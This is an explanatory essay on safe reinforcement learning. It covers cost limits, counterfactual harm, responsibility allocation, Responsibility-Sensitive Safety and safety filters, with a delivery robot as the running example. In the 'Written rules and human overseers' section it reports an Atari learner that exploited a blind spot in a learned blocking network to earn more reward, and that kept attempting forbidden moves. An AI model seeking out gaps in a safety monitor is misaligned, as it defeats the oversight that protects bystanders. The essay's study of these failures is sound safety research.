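The Martian-terrain method of Murali and colleagues relies on a third kind of prior knowledge, that safety changes smoothly across the terrain. If a spot has a safety score of at least 5, the threshold is 3, and the score can change by at most 1 per metre, every spot within two metres is safe too. The method also requires exact knowledge of where each move will take the learner. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar knowledge. If the designer knows the robot's dynamics and the constraints, the controller can restrict the robot to movements along the edge of the safe region.

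A learner can also take smaller steps. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), no update may use up more than half of the margin that reliably remains before the policy reaches a limit. If the margin is 0.4, the next policy keeps at least 0.2. The guarantee covers the slightly altered policies that the learner runs to explore, and holds with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates and δ is the chance of failure in each. With 1,000 updates and a δ of one in a million, the probability is at least 99.9 per cent.

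*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper whose subtitle refers to zero constraint violation, proves this only for the period after an initial estimation phase. During that phase the learner may break the limit, and the proof bounds only the total violation. In most of these methods, "safe" also means that the expected total cost is below the limit, which does not rule out an injury.

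Pedestrians also react to a robot, unlike the tyres in the race-car test. An operator could record how people behave around a slow, human-controlled robot, but they may behave differently around one that tries new manoeuvres, and the difference is hard to bound reliably.

### Learners that must try everything

If a designer supplies no such knowledge and asks the learner to do well in any world it might face, the prospects are bleak. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment that a computer program could describe, such an agent's performance eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up.

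They first prove that such an agent must keep trying every sequence of actions forever. Suppose the agent stops testing some sequence after 50 attempts. There is a possible world, identical to the real one so far, in which attempt 51 leads to the highest reward forever. The agent would miss it, so it would not be optimal in that world. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found one could safely stop looking.

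The main theorem holds because the agent tries everything. If the agent keeps getting chances to cause an event with probability at least ε, it takes infinitely many of them, and the probability that the event has not happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.01, this bound is below 1 per cent after 500 attempts. So, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to cause it.

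Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the agent's own destruction, which explains their title. But the theorem covers any event, including "the robot pushes somebody under a bus". An asymptotically optimal robot would eventually do this unless it lost the opportunity, for example because it broke down or its owner locked it in a depot. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Because he never tested this, he could not be asymptotically optimal.

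The theorem concerns agents that run forever and cannot rule out any computable world, so it does not predict what a delivery robot will do over a limited time. But it does show that, to explore safely, a designer must either rule out some worlds in advance, as the methods above do, or accept that the learner may never find the best policy.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that accepts the second loss. It never explores on its own and instead hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and it asks for help less and less. The mentor need not be an expert, but must be trusted not to cause the harm in question. Cohen and colleagues think a simple veto would work better if the mentor can recognise dangerous actions as they come up. But they worry that a mentor may avoid some complicated disaster only because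 it is unfamiliar, and would not recognise it if the agent proposed it.

### One limit for everybody, or one for each person

All of these methods keep some quantity below a limit, and the choice of quantity determines who is protected. Suppose ten pedestrians regularly use a street, and the operator sets a pooled limit of 0.1 expected minor injuries a month. The robot could meet this limit by exposing each pedestrian to 0.01 expected injuries. It could also meet it by exposing one pedestrian to the full 0.1 and the other nine to none, and it probably will if she lives beside the most convenient shortcut. An individual limit of 0.02 would prevent this.

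Individual limits of 0.02 alone would allow a total of 0.2, twice the pooled limit. An operator who cares about both the total and its distribution could impose both kinds of limit, so a total of 0.1 would have to be spread over at least five people.

Mathematically, this requires one constraint and one multiplier per person. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, set out a problem of this form for N agents. With harm as the cost, and leaving out their averaging over agents, the expression to optimise becomes:

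$$J_R(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\big(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\big)$$

Here J_Cᵢ is the expected cost to person i and dᵢ is that person's limit. If the robot exceeds the limit only for the woman beside the shortcut, only her multiplier rises, and the robot learns to give her more room.

A limit for each person is hard to apply because a robot does not know who the people on a pavement are. Recognising them from day to day would mean tracking their movements, which many would consider a harm in itself. The operator could instead set a limit for each encounter, which needs no identification. But with a limit of 0.02 per encounter, a wheelchair user who met the robot twenty times a month could bear a total of 0.4 (20 × 0.02). Limits for each street or group are a compromise. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a constrained problem with separate tolerances to enforce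 fairness between social groups. The section on online platforms covers how groups can share the burden of exploration.

### When several learners share a limit

A Markov game is a decision problem in which several agents act in the same world, and a constrained Markov game adds costs and limits. Although this framework can represent the interests of several parties, the costs usually belong to the agents being trained. Dai and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated wireless network, and their constraints depend on each trained agent's own situation and actions. If the network interfered with a neighbour's phone, no constraint would limit that interference unless the designer added one.

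Zheng and colleagues use one cost and one budget for a whole team. In one of their tasks, robots carry a heavy load together past an obstacle. If the load hits the obstacle, the shared cost records the collision but doesn't show which robot should have moved differently. Blaming all of them equally can leave the team stuck, because robots that were pushing usefully towards the goal learn to stop. Zheng and colleagues instead divide the blame according to how strongly each robot's actions affected the violation. With this method, the robots delivered the load without a violation 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as with other constrained methods.

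The same technique could help bystanders if the designer counted a collision between the load and a passer-by toward the team's cost. It would identify which robot to correct, but it needs a model of how each action affects everything that follows, including the passer-by's movements. Without a separate limit for the passer-by, the team could still accept more risk to her in exchange for scraping the walls less.

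### A car that counts everyone's risk

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) report the most direct test of a constraint on other people's risk. They trained a simulated car on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in American cities, and tested it on 75 others. The learner chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a time to reach them, and conventional controllers drive the car to those targets.

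Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The program estimates the probability by comparing the car's planned path with the predicted positions of other road users. Harm is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with a person's change in speed in the collision, which is larger for the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula uses a change in speed of 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car.

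The cost combines three terms with equal weights of 3.33:

- The average term is the mean risk over all road users.
- The equality term is the mean difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The worst-case term depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.

The equality term makes the pooled cost depend on how risk is distributed among people. If ten pedestrians each bear a risk of 0.01, the average term is 0.01 and the equality term is 0. If one pedestrian bears a risk of 0.1 and the others bear none, the average term is still 0.01, but the equality term is 0.02 because nine of the 45 pairs differ by 0.1. Leaving aside the worst-case term, the weighted cost triples from about 0.033 to 0.1.

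But the cost can also fall when someone's risk rises. Suppose one of two road users has a risk of 0.1 and the other has none. The average term is 0.05 and the equality term is 0.1, which gives a weighted cost of 0.5. If the car exposes the second person to a risk of 0.1 as well, the average term rises to 0.1, the equality term drops to 0, and the cost falls to 0.33 (again without the worst-case term). Individual limits do not have this flaw, because endangering one person never helps the learner meet another person's limit.

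Li and Okhrin compared several versions of the learner. The table gives the risk to other road users in the test scenes, with the spread after the ± sign. Where a version has a cost limit, the limit is 0.6:

| Version | Everyone's risk counted | Only the car's risk counted |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.099 ± 0.070 |
| Constraint, but no memory of earlier moments | 0.213 ± 0.193 | 0.158 ± 0.131 |
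| Penalty in the reward, no constraint | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.164 ± 0.112 |

A car with no risk term scored 0.398 ± 0.177, even though its reward included penalties of 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. In one scene, it tried to squeeze past a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. A car using the full method, which counts everyone's risk, stayed behind the cyclist.

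When the full method counted only the car's own risk, it still reduced the risk to others from 0.398 to 0.099, about nine-tenths of the total reduction. This makes sense for collisions, because a car that avoids a collision also protects whoever it would have hit. It would not carry over to harms that the car does not share, such as a blocked cycle lane. Counting everyone's risk lowered the risk to others further, to 0.071, but this difference is small compared with the spreads. Counting everyone also gave the lower average at looser cost limits, with 0.088 against 0.157 at a limit of 0.75 and 0.099 against 0.119 at a limit of 1.0, so the direction of the effect is consistent for the full method.

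For the version without memory, including other people's safety in the cost made the result worse at a limit of 0.6. Li and Okhrin attribute such reversals to ineffective training. Costs were close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes, so the learner had few dangerous moments to learn from. Their full method replays surprising moments more often. In the training results they show for a limit of 1.0, only this version settled within the limit. Including other people's safety in the cost is therefore not enough if the algorithm can't keep the cost within the limit.

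Li and Okhrin do not state whether the recorded road users react to the car. The program predicts the paths of pedestrians and cyclists by adding random noise to their recorded future paths, which suggests that these road users follow the recording whatever the car does. If so, a cyclist never brakes or swerves because the car came too close, and the results do not show how the policy would affect people who respond to the car.

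### Limits on the average and limits at every step

A limit on expected total cost can also allow harm concentrated at certain moments. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that reaches a crowded area. Suppose the delivery robot meets a crowd on one day in ten and has an expected cost of 0.8 on those days and zero on the others. Its average is 0.08, within a limit of 0.1. But once the robot has reached the crowd, the people there face an expected cost eight times the limit, and the zero-cost days don't reduce it.

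Gan and Mandal's solution requires the expected future cost to stay within a bound after every sequence of events that could occur. The bound can depend on the situation, so a designer could make it stricter near a school. Under this requirement, a policy can sometimes earn more reward by remembering past events. In their example, a process starts in one of two places with equal probability, and both lead to a third place where a risky action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The bound is 0 from one starting place and 1 from the other. A policy that remembers where it started can take the risky action when the bound is 1, which is half the time, while a policy that considers only its present situation must always avoid it. Gan and Mandal's algorithm computes such policies efficiently, but it needs a complete model of the world, which a learner does not have.

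A limit at every step is stricter still, because the learner must keep a measure of danger below a threshold at each moment and cannot offset a bad moment with good ones. But a situation can meet the threshold now and still make a later violation unavoidable, a distinction that *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes precise. Suppose a robot must stay half a metre from people and is moving towards a man one metre away. If it needs a full metre to stop, it is within the rule now but will soon break it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore requires every policy that the learner tries to remain safe indefinitely. Ending the experiment just before a collision does not make a policy safe, because the robot is still moving.

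Training a neural network to give a separate multiplier λ for every situation can enforce limits at each step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this tends to make the swings worse. As the policy changes, the learner visits different situations, and the network can lose the penalty it learned for a hazard that is still there. The paper also proposes a more stable way to train the network.

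A limit at every step protects bystanders during each encounter, which a limit on the average does not. But it can be impossible to meet. A robot cannot guarantee half a metre of distance if people are free to walk up to it, so a workable rule has to separate the harm the learner causes from what others cause. The next section discusses this distinction.

### Absolute limits

The strictest limit on serious harm is zero. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value they would produce. A learner with such a constraint would compare actions by the forbidden harm first and consider reward only to break ties, so no reward could outweigh that harm.

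Barrington argues that an absolute ban on extremely harmful acts protects against mistakes in an AI system's goals. If a system concludes that it should kill a million people, it is far more likely to be faulty than to be right about what its designers want, so a ban will almost always improve the result. Barrington also argues that a ban stops a learner from trying such acts even once during exploration, and that little is lost because these acts are very unlikely to be the best ones. The ban would also give some protection when a simulator has failed to prepare a system for the real world.

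The standard objection is that almost everything carries some risk. A driver on the way to the supermarket has a tiny chance of killing someone. If the rule forbids any risk of killing, nobody may drive, and the delivery robot may not leave its depot. If it forbids only actions that are certain to kill, it permits one with a 90 per cent chance of killing. A constrained problem has the same difficulty when the cost limit is 0, because any action with a positive probability of harm then exceeds it.

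Barrington replies that the system should multiply the probability of each forbidden harm by its severity and round the result to the nearest multiple of some small number. Suppose one death counts as 1 and the system rounds to the nearest 0.0001. A shortcut with a one in 100,000 chance of killing somebody has an expected harm of 0.00001, which rounds to zero, so the robot may take it if the benefit is large enough. A one in 1,000 chance of killing one person and a one in 100,000 chance of killing a hundred both have an expected harm of 0.001, which does not round to zero. Because the system rounds the expected harm and not the probability, it does not ignore a catastrophe just because it is unlikely.

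But small risks add up. If fifty robots each take the shortcut a hundred times a day, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 a day, or one every twenty days, even though the risk from each trip rounds to zero. Barrington recognises that someone could divide a forbidden risk into many permissible ones, and suggests rounding more finely as an agent's past risks accumulate. For a fleet, this only works if the robots share one running total of risk, because the woman at the bus stop is exposed to all fifty, and to any robots other companies send down the same street.

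## Counting only the harm the learner causes

Suppose a man looking at his phone steps off the kerb in front of the delivery robot, so late that even full braking cannot prevent contact. If the training algorithm counts every such event fully against the robot, there may be no policy that meets the limit, in which case the Lagrange multiplier λ keeps growing. With the earlier limit of two close passes a day and a step size of 0.1, three unavoidable passes a day would raise λ by 0.1 every day. After a year it would be above 36, although 1.5 was enough to discourage the shortcut. A robot that had the option would learn to stay in its depot. But if the algorithm counted nothing whenever a pedestrian stepped out, the robot could speed past a crowded bus stop and receive no penalty for the result.

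In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) count only the harm a learner causes beyond what a safe default policy would have caused in the same circumstances. Engineers often avoid having to separate the learner's harm from other harm by starting each training run in a situation they believe is safe. Vaskov and colleagues object that the learner then rarely practises near the edge of the safe region, and may behave badly if someone else's actions push it there.

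### Charging the excess over a default

The idea comes from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), which gives the example of a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80 per cent survive (60 plus half of the remaining 40). A drastic drug cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The survival rate is the same, but half of the patients the drastic drug kills would have lived without treatment. Its counterfactual harm is 0.1, and the mild drug's is zero.

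Vaskov and colleagues turn this into a constraint for a learner that acts over many steps. Let g measure how badly the learner is breaking a safety rule, with positive values for violations. At each moment t, the harm is:

$$H(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{learner}}-\max(0,\,G_{\text{default}})\big)\Big]$$

G_learner is the worst violation that follows moment t, with later violations discounted. G_default is the worst violation expected if the default policy had taken over at moment t and the same chance events had happened. If the learner did worse, the difference counts as harm it caused. The constraint takes the largest harm in each run, again with discounting, and requires the average over all runs to be zero.

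Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, and the default is to brake at 6 m/s². The default still hits her at 2 metres per second, because 10² − 2 × 6 × 8 = 4, and the square root of 4 is 2. If g is simply the speed of impact, and discounting is left out, the charges are:

| What the learner does | Speed of impact | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | 2 m/s | 0 |
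| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 6 m/s | 4 |
| Does not brake | 10 m/s | 8 |
| Swerves and misses her | none | 0 |

The learner gets no credit for preventing harm, so it cannot offset an injury on Tuesday with a rescue on Monday. A weaker version of the constraint compares only averages over chance events, which allows some offsetting. For example, if a road is icy half the time, the learner might hit somebody at 2 metres per second when the road is dry and nobody when it is icy, while the default would hit somebody at that speed only when it is icy. The averages are equal, so the weaker constraint counts no harm. The full constraint counts the injury on the dry road, because the person hit there is worse off than under the default.

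### Looking back before the emergency

A comparison that starts when the pedestrian steps out takes the car's speed as fixed. But a car approaching at 9 metres per second would have stopped in 6.75 metres and missed her, so the program must also run the comparison from earlier moments. One second earlier, the car was 18 metres away and full braking would have stopped it in 8.3 metres, so the replay ends without a collision. The learner that braked perfectly at the last moment is now penalised for its impact of 2 metres per second, and the one that braked weakly is penalised for its full impact of 6 metres per second.

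Always braking works well as the default for a wall or a parked lorry, because there is a last point at which braking is still enough, and the learner is penalised for passing it. It works less well for people who appear without warning. A replay that brakes from any earlier moment stops the car safely short of the person, even if nothing suggested that anyone would step out. The learner would then be penalised for having been on the road, and the original problem would return. A more reasonable default for traffic is to drive at a cautious speed and brake when someone appears. At 7 metres per second, a car needs about 4 metres to stop, so the learner would be penalised for the extra speed that made the collision unavoidable.

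### Two tests in simulation

Vaskov and colleagues tested the constraint on a rover in a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip, and on a truck parking its trailer. In both tasks the default was to brake as hard as possible, with the rover also steering towards the middle of the corridor and the truck keeping its wheels at the same angle. They tested each trained policy from 20,000 random starts. The default could not avoid a violation from half of the rover's starts and 22 per cent of the truck's.

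| Probability of causing harm | Rover | Tractor-trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on the amount of harm | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Variant that constrains the probability of harm | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Eight other formulations | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.14 to 0.23 |

The main version did best with the truck, where its violations were also the least severe. With the rover, the variant did best and the main version was average. Vaskov and colleagues explain why the variant did worse with the truck. When a collision was unavoidable, the learner caused no harm only if it braked exactly as hard as the default, and a policy that samples its actions from a bell curve rarely does. The variant counts every small shortfall in braking as a full case of harm, while the main version counts it as a small amount of harm.

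Both tests were single-agent simulations in which the vehicle's surroundings did not react to it. Like other constraints enforced through an adjustable penalty, this one gave no protection during training. Vaskov and colleagues prefer such methods for simulations, where a crash damages nothing.

Real bystanders react. If a woman twists her ankle jumping clear of a speeding robot, a measure that counts only collisions records no harm. A program that replays the scene with a slower robot must also predict whether she would still have jumped.

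### The outcome that nobody observes

A scene on a real street cannot be repeated with the same random numbers, as it can in a simulator. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) estimate harm from ordinary records, in which each person experiences only one of the possible actions. They define the harm rate as the share of people for whom an action turns out worse than a reference action would have been. In a made-up example with four patients, operating at both stages gives a total benefit of 30 and a harm rate of one half, while operating only at the first stage gives 29 and one quarter.

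If outcomes follow bell curves, the harm rate is:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r'-r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2-2\rho\,\sigma\sigma'}}\right)$$

Here r and σ are the average and spread of outcomes under the action, r′ and σ′ are the same for the reference, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The correlation ρ measures how much the people who do well under one action would also do well under the other.

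Suppose the delivery robot's new route delays passers-by one second less on average than the old one, and the delays on each route have a standard deviation of one second. If ρ, the correlation between a person's delays on the two routes, is 0, the new route makes 24 per cent of them worse off; if ρ is 0.9, it makes about 1 per cent worse off. The operator cannot measure ρ, because nobody meets the robot on both routes at once. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. An operator that reported only the most favourable one could hide most of the harm.

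### When several parties cause the harm

Comparing an action with a default can miss harm that someone else would otherwise have caused. In an example that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so by a simple comparison Alice did him no harm. Two companies' robots could avoid a penalty in the same way if each blocked a dropped kerb whenever the other left it free.

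Richens and colleagues solve this by holding Eve's behaviour fixed. Eve did not steal the clubs in reality, so she does not steal them in the replay, and Alice is responsible for the loss. But holding other parties' behaviour fixed can also give the wrong answer. If a robot knocks a child over to get him out of the way of a lorry, comparing what happened with a replay in which the lorry never approaches would count only the bruise. Someone has to decide which effects on other parties belong in the comparison.

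Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide responsibility among robots that cause no trouble alone. In one of their examples, warehouse robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor and together block it for human workers. A central monitor computes a joint penalty and asks, for each robot, how much lower the penalty would be if that robot had been carrying something else. Robot i's share of the joint penalty R is:

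$$B_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R,\qquad b_i=\tfrac12\big(R_{\max}+\epsilon+R-R_i^{\min}\big)$$

R_max is the largest possible joint penalty, ε is a tiny constant, and R_i^min is the lowest penalty robot i could have achieved by changing only its own load. Suppose the joint penalty R is 6 and R_max is 10. Two robots carry large shelves, and either could have lowered the penalty to 4 by carrying a small one. A third already has a small load and could not have lowered the penalty. The first two get about 2.1 points of blame each and the third gets about 1.8, so the formula only slightly favours the robot that did nothing wrong.

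In a test with two real robots, the method reduced the share of states with side effects to 10.33 per cent. The share was 40.33 per cent for robots that ignored side effects, 46.83 per cent for those with rewards adapted from *Be Considerate*, and 38.86 per cent for those with rewards adapted from another common way of assigning credit. All the robots in this system cooperate and answer to one monitor, but robots from rival companies would not. The robots also put finishing their tasks strictly ahead of avoiding side effects, so they would still block the corridor if their tasks required it.

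Under this method, the robots' shares always add up to the whole penalty, even if a child ran into the corridor against the rules. This is lenient toward the child, but it can penalize robots for something that none of them could have prevented.

Other researchers infer responsibility from how people behave. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, learned from driving data how road users share the work of avoiding a collision, so that a car need not assume the worst of everyone. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, define a party's responsibility as its willingness to depart from what it wants to do. Leaving out some small terms, their model picks the movements u that minimise:

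$$\sum_i \gamma_i\,\lVert u_i-u_i^{\text{desired}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to no collision}$$

A party with a larger weight γ yields less. In a simplified example, a robot with weight 0.2 and a pedestrian with weight 0.8 must move a total of one metre apart. The robot moves 0.8 metres and the pedestrian moves 0.2 metres.

Remy and colleagues fitted the weights to five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection. Nobody can observe true responsibility, so they checked how well the model predicted movement. Its average error over one second was about 0.2 metres, compared with 0.41 metres for a model in which nobody gave way. In one scene, the model assigned more responsibility to a car that reached the intersection later, as a human observer would expect. They left pedestrians for future work.

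Learned shares describe who usually gives way, which may differ from who should. If people habitually jump aside for fast vans, shares learned from that behaviour will place much of the responsibility for avoiding a collision on the people. A child who runs into the road without looking does nothing to avoid one, so in the example above the gap would be 0.2 metres too small unless the robot noticed in time and compensated.

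### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers can also write down in advance what a responsible driver must do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns the legal duty of reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it cannot see well, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

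The first rule requires a minimum distance from the car in front:

$$d_{\min}=\max\!\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The rear car has speed v_r and response time ρ. It may accelerate at up to a while responding, and must then brake at b_min or harder. The front car has speed v_f, and the rear driver may assume that it will never brake harder than b_max. If both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the required distance is 9.1 metres. With no limit on how hard the front car can brake, it is 15.3 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

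An operator could count harm against a learner only when it breaks one of these rules, which would not require a replay. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) presents as a theorem that nobody who follows the policy will be held responsible for an accident. The paper also notes that, because of delays, two cars may determine different start times for the same danger. RSS leaves some accidents with no responsible party. For example, if a car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the car behind may hit that vehicle without breaking any rule.

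For pedestrians, the result depends on who has priority. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority, so a car at 10 metres per second, with the numbers above, must start to respond when it is 15.8 metres from someone standing in the road. On a road where cars have priority, a driver may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. If someone steps out too close for the car to stop, the car is not responsible, though it must still try to avoid the collision. A driver may also assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run out.

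Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules of RSS, but a four-year-old cannot be expected to follow them. RSS guarantees that a car will not be to blame for an accident, which matters a great deal to its manufacturer but is a much weaker guarantee for a child. The line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving also depends on what a particular society accepts, as *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out.

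### Who chooses the default?

How much harm is attributed to a system depends on the default it is compared with. In January 2026, a Waymo driverless taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that driver is the default, the car caused no excess harm by this estimate.

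The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the collision and said it was looking at whether the car had shown appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with children around (The Washington Times, 2026). That could include the car's speed before the child appeared. Simple arithmetic suggests that a car approaching at 15 mph and braking equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching the child. Waymo's comparison starts with the car already travelling at 17 mph. A regulator that used RSS could address approach speed by changing what cars may assume in different places, so that near a school they had to expect hidden children to run out.

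Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default action, which they think depends on the question. If a patient dies untreated, a doctor whose guidelines required treatment has harmed the patient, because the default is to treat, but a passer-by with no duty of care has not, because the default is to walk on. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead define harm by comparing a person's outcome with a default level of welfare. They too expect people to disagree about the default, and consider it an advantage that their definition makes the disagreement explicit.

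In one example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Compared with a default of doing nothing, the car helped Bob, because the collision would have injured him more severely. Bob says he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury, and compared with that default, the car harmed him. Bob's default may be better for him, but it puts people in the oncoming lane at risk, and they have no say in the dispute.

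Even a default that sounds neutral can be dangerous. Doing nothing was a useful default for side-effect penalties, because comparing outcomes with the starting situation instead made a learner take a customer's sushi. But for a moving car, doing nothing can mean continuing at the same speed. Braking is usually safer, but a robot that brakes in a doorway blocks it, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway endangers the car behind.

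An operator also has a financial reason to choose a lenient default. Suppose the delivery company's current robot makes two close passes a day and a new policy makes three. The new policy is penalized for one pass if the default is the current robot, but for all three if the default is a street without robots. The company would probably choose the current robot. If it then made the new policy the default for the next round of training, and did the same after each later round, the robot could get a little worse every time without ever being penalized for more than one extra pass per day.

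## Blocking dangerous trial actions, and robots that learn near people

Welfare terms and cost limits gradually change which actions the learner chooses, and the learner usually does some harm before it changes. A safety filter, or shield, sits between the learner and the motors, so it can protect bystanders even from the learner's first random move, if its designers correctly identified what is dangerous.

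### How a filter works

Each cycle has four steps:

1. The learner proposes an action, such as passing a pedestrian on the left.
2. The filter calculates where the action would take the robot and where the people nearby could be by then.
3. It checks that the robot would still have a safe fallback, usually braking to a stop.
4. If so, the robot goes ahead. If not, the filter substitutes another action, usually the fallback it approved in the previous cycle.

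The last step makes the protection continuous. The robot starts at rest and moves only if it has a checked way to stop at the end of the move. If the next check fails, it carries out that stop. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a filter of this kind for a robot arm. The learner chooses a new target position up to five times a second, while the filter runs 250 times a second, so the filter can interrupt a movement that was safe when it began.

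Gu and colleagues distinguish three ways to deal with an unsafe action. Suppose the delivery robot plans to pass 30 centimetres from a man at a café table, and the filter requires 50. Masking would have removed that path from the learner's options. With replacement, the filter might make the robot brake instead. With projection, it would choose the nearest safe action, moving the path 20 centimetres farther from the man. Projection changes the learner's plan least, but it requires accurately calculating the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

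### Written rules and human overseers

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden moves. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) wrote such lists for five simple video games. In one game the player crosses a road, and a rule forbids moving up when a car is close and directly above. Whenever ε-greedy exploration calls for a random action, the program picks one that the rules permit. A stricter version also applies the rules to the actions the learner rates highest.

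For the fleet of delivery robots that takes 4,000 random actions a day, such a filter would block the ones its rules cover, but it can't guarantee protection from hazards nobody thought of. The rules also depend only on where things are now, so they can permit a move that leads to a dead end. If every action breaks a rule, Nikonova and colleagues' program picks one at random, which would be a poor last resort on a street.

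A person can also recognise dangers that nobody has written down. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human overseer watch a learner play three Atari games for about four and a half hours and block every action that was about to cause a "catastrophe". In Pong, for example, the overseer stopped the learner from moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen. A neural network trained on the overseer's decisions then took over the blocking. With this protection, the learner caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while an unsupervised learner caused more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, which has more ways to die, deaths continued but fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

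After the learner had mastered Pong, it still attempted the forbidden move about once in a hundred games, because further training kept erasing what it had learned about the penalty. An operator who removed the filter after training would have exposed people to these attempts.

The Road Runner learner also found a gap in an early version of the network. It could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. After 16 million frames, it found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen, where the network did not recognise the danger. A learner that keeps exploring will tend to find such gaps whenever they lead to more reward.

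Human oversight also takes a great deal of labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per dangerous one, and N is the number of dangerous examples the network needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. If the learner had been careful, with one dangerous attempt in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. An equally careful delivery robot making 200 decisions an hour would need 60,000 hours to produce them.

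The overseer also needs time to react. The researchers slowed the games down and chose only catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment. They couldn't slow down events on a real street, where a robot may be going too fast to stop by the time a person sees the danger.

### Barrier functions

A filter can also calculate how close the robot is to danger. A control barrier function h gives each situation a number, which is positive when the situation is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. In situation x, the filter permits an action u only if:

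$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x)$$

The term on the left is the rate at which h changes under the action, and α is a positive constant. The inequality allows h to fall quickly far from danger, only slowly close to danger, and not at all when h is zero. If it holds at every moment, a robot that starts in the safe region never leaves it.

Let h be the distance to a person in metres minus 0.5, and let α be 1 per second. If the person is standing still 2.5 metres away, h is 2 and the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre, h is 0.5 and the limit falls to 0.5 metres per second. If the person then walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the gap is closing faster than the rule allows, so the robot must back away at 0.5 metres per second or more.

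The guarantee requires a correct model of how the robot moves, a good measurement of how the person moves, and at least one action that satisfies the inequality. A robot with a wall behind it may have no such action. Engineers can make this less likely by including the braking distance in h, so that the robot slows down earlier.

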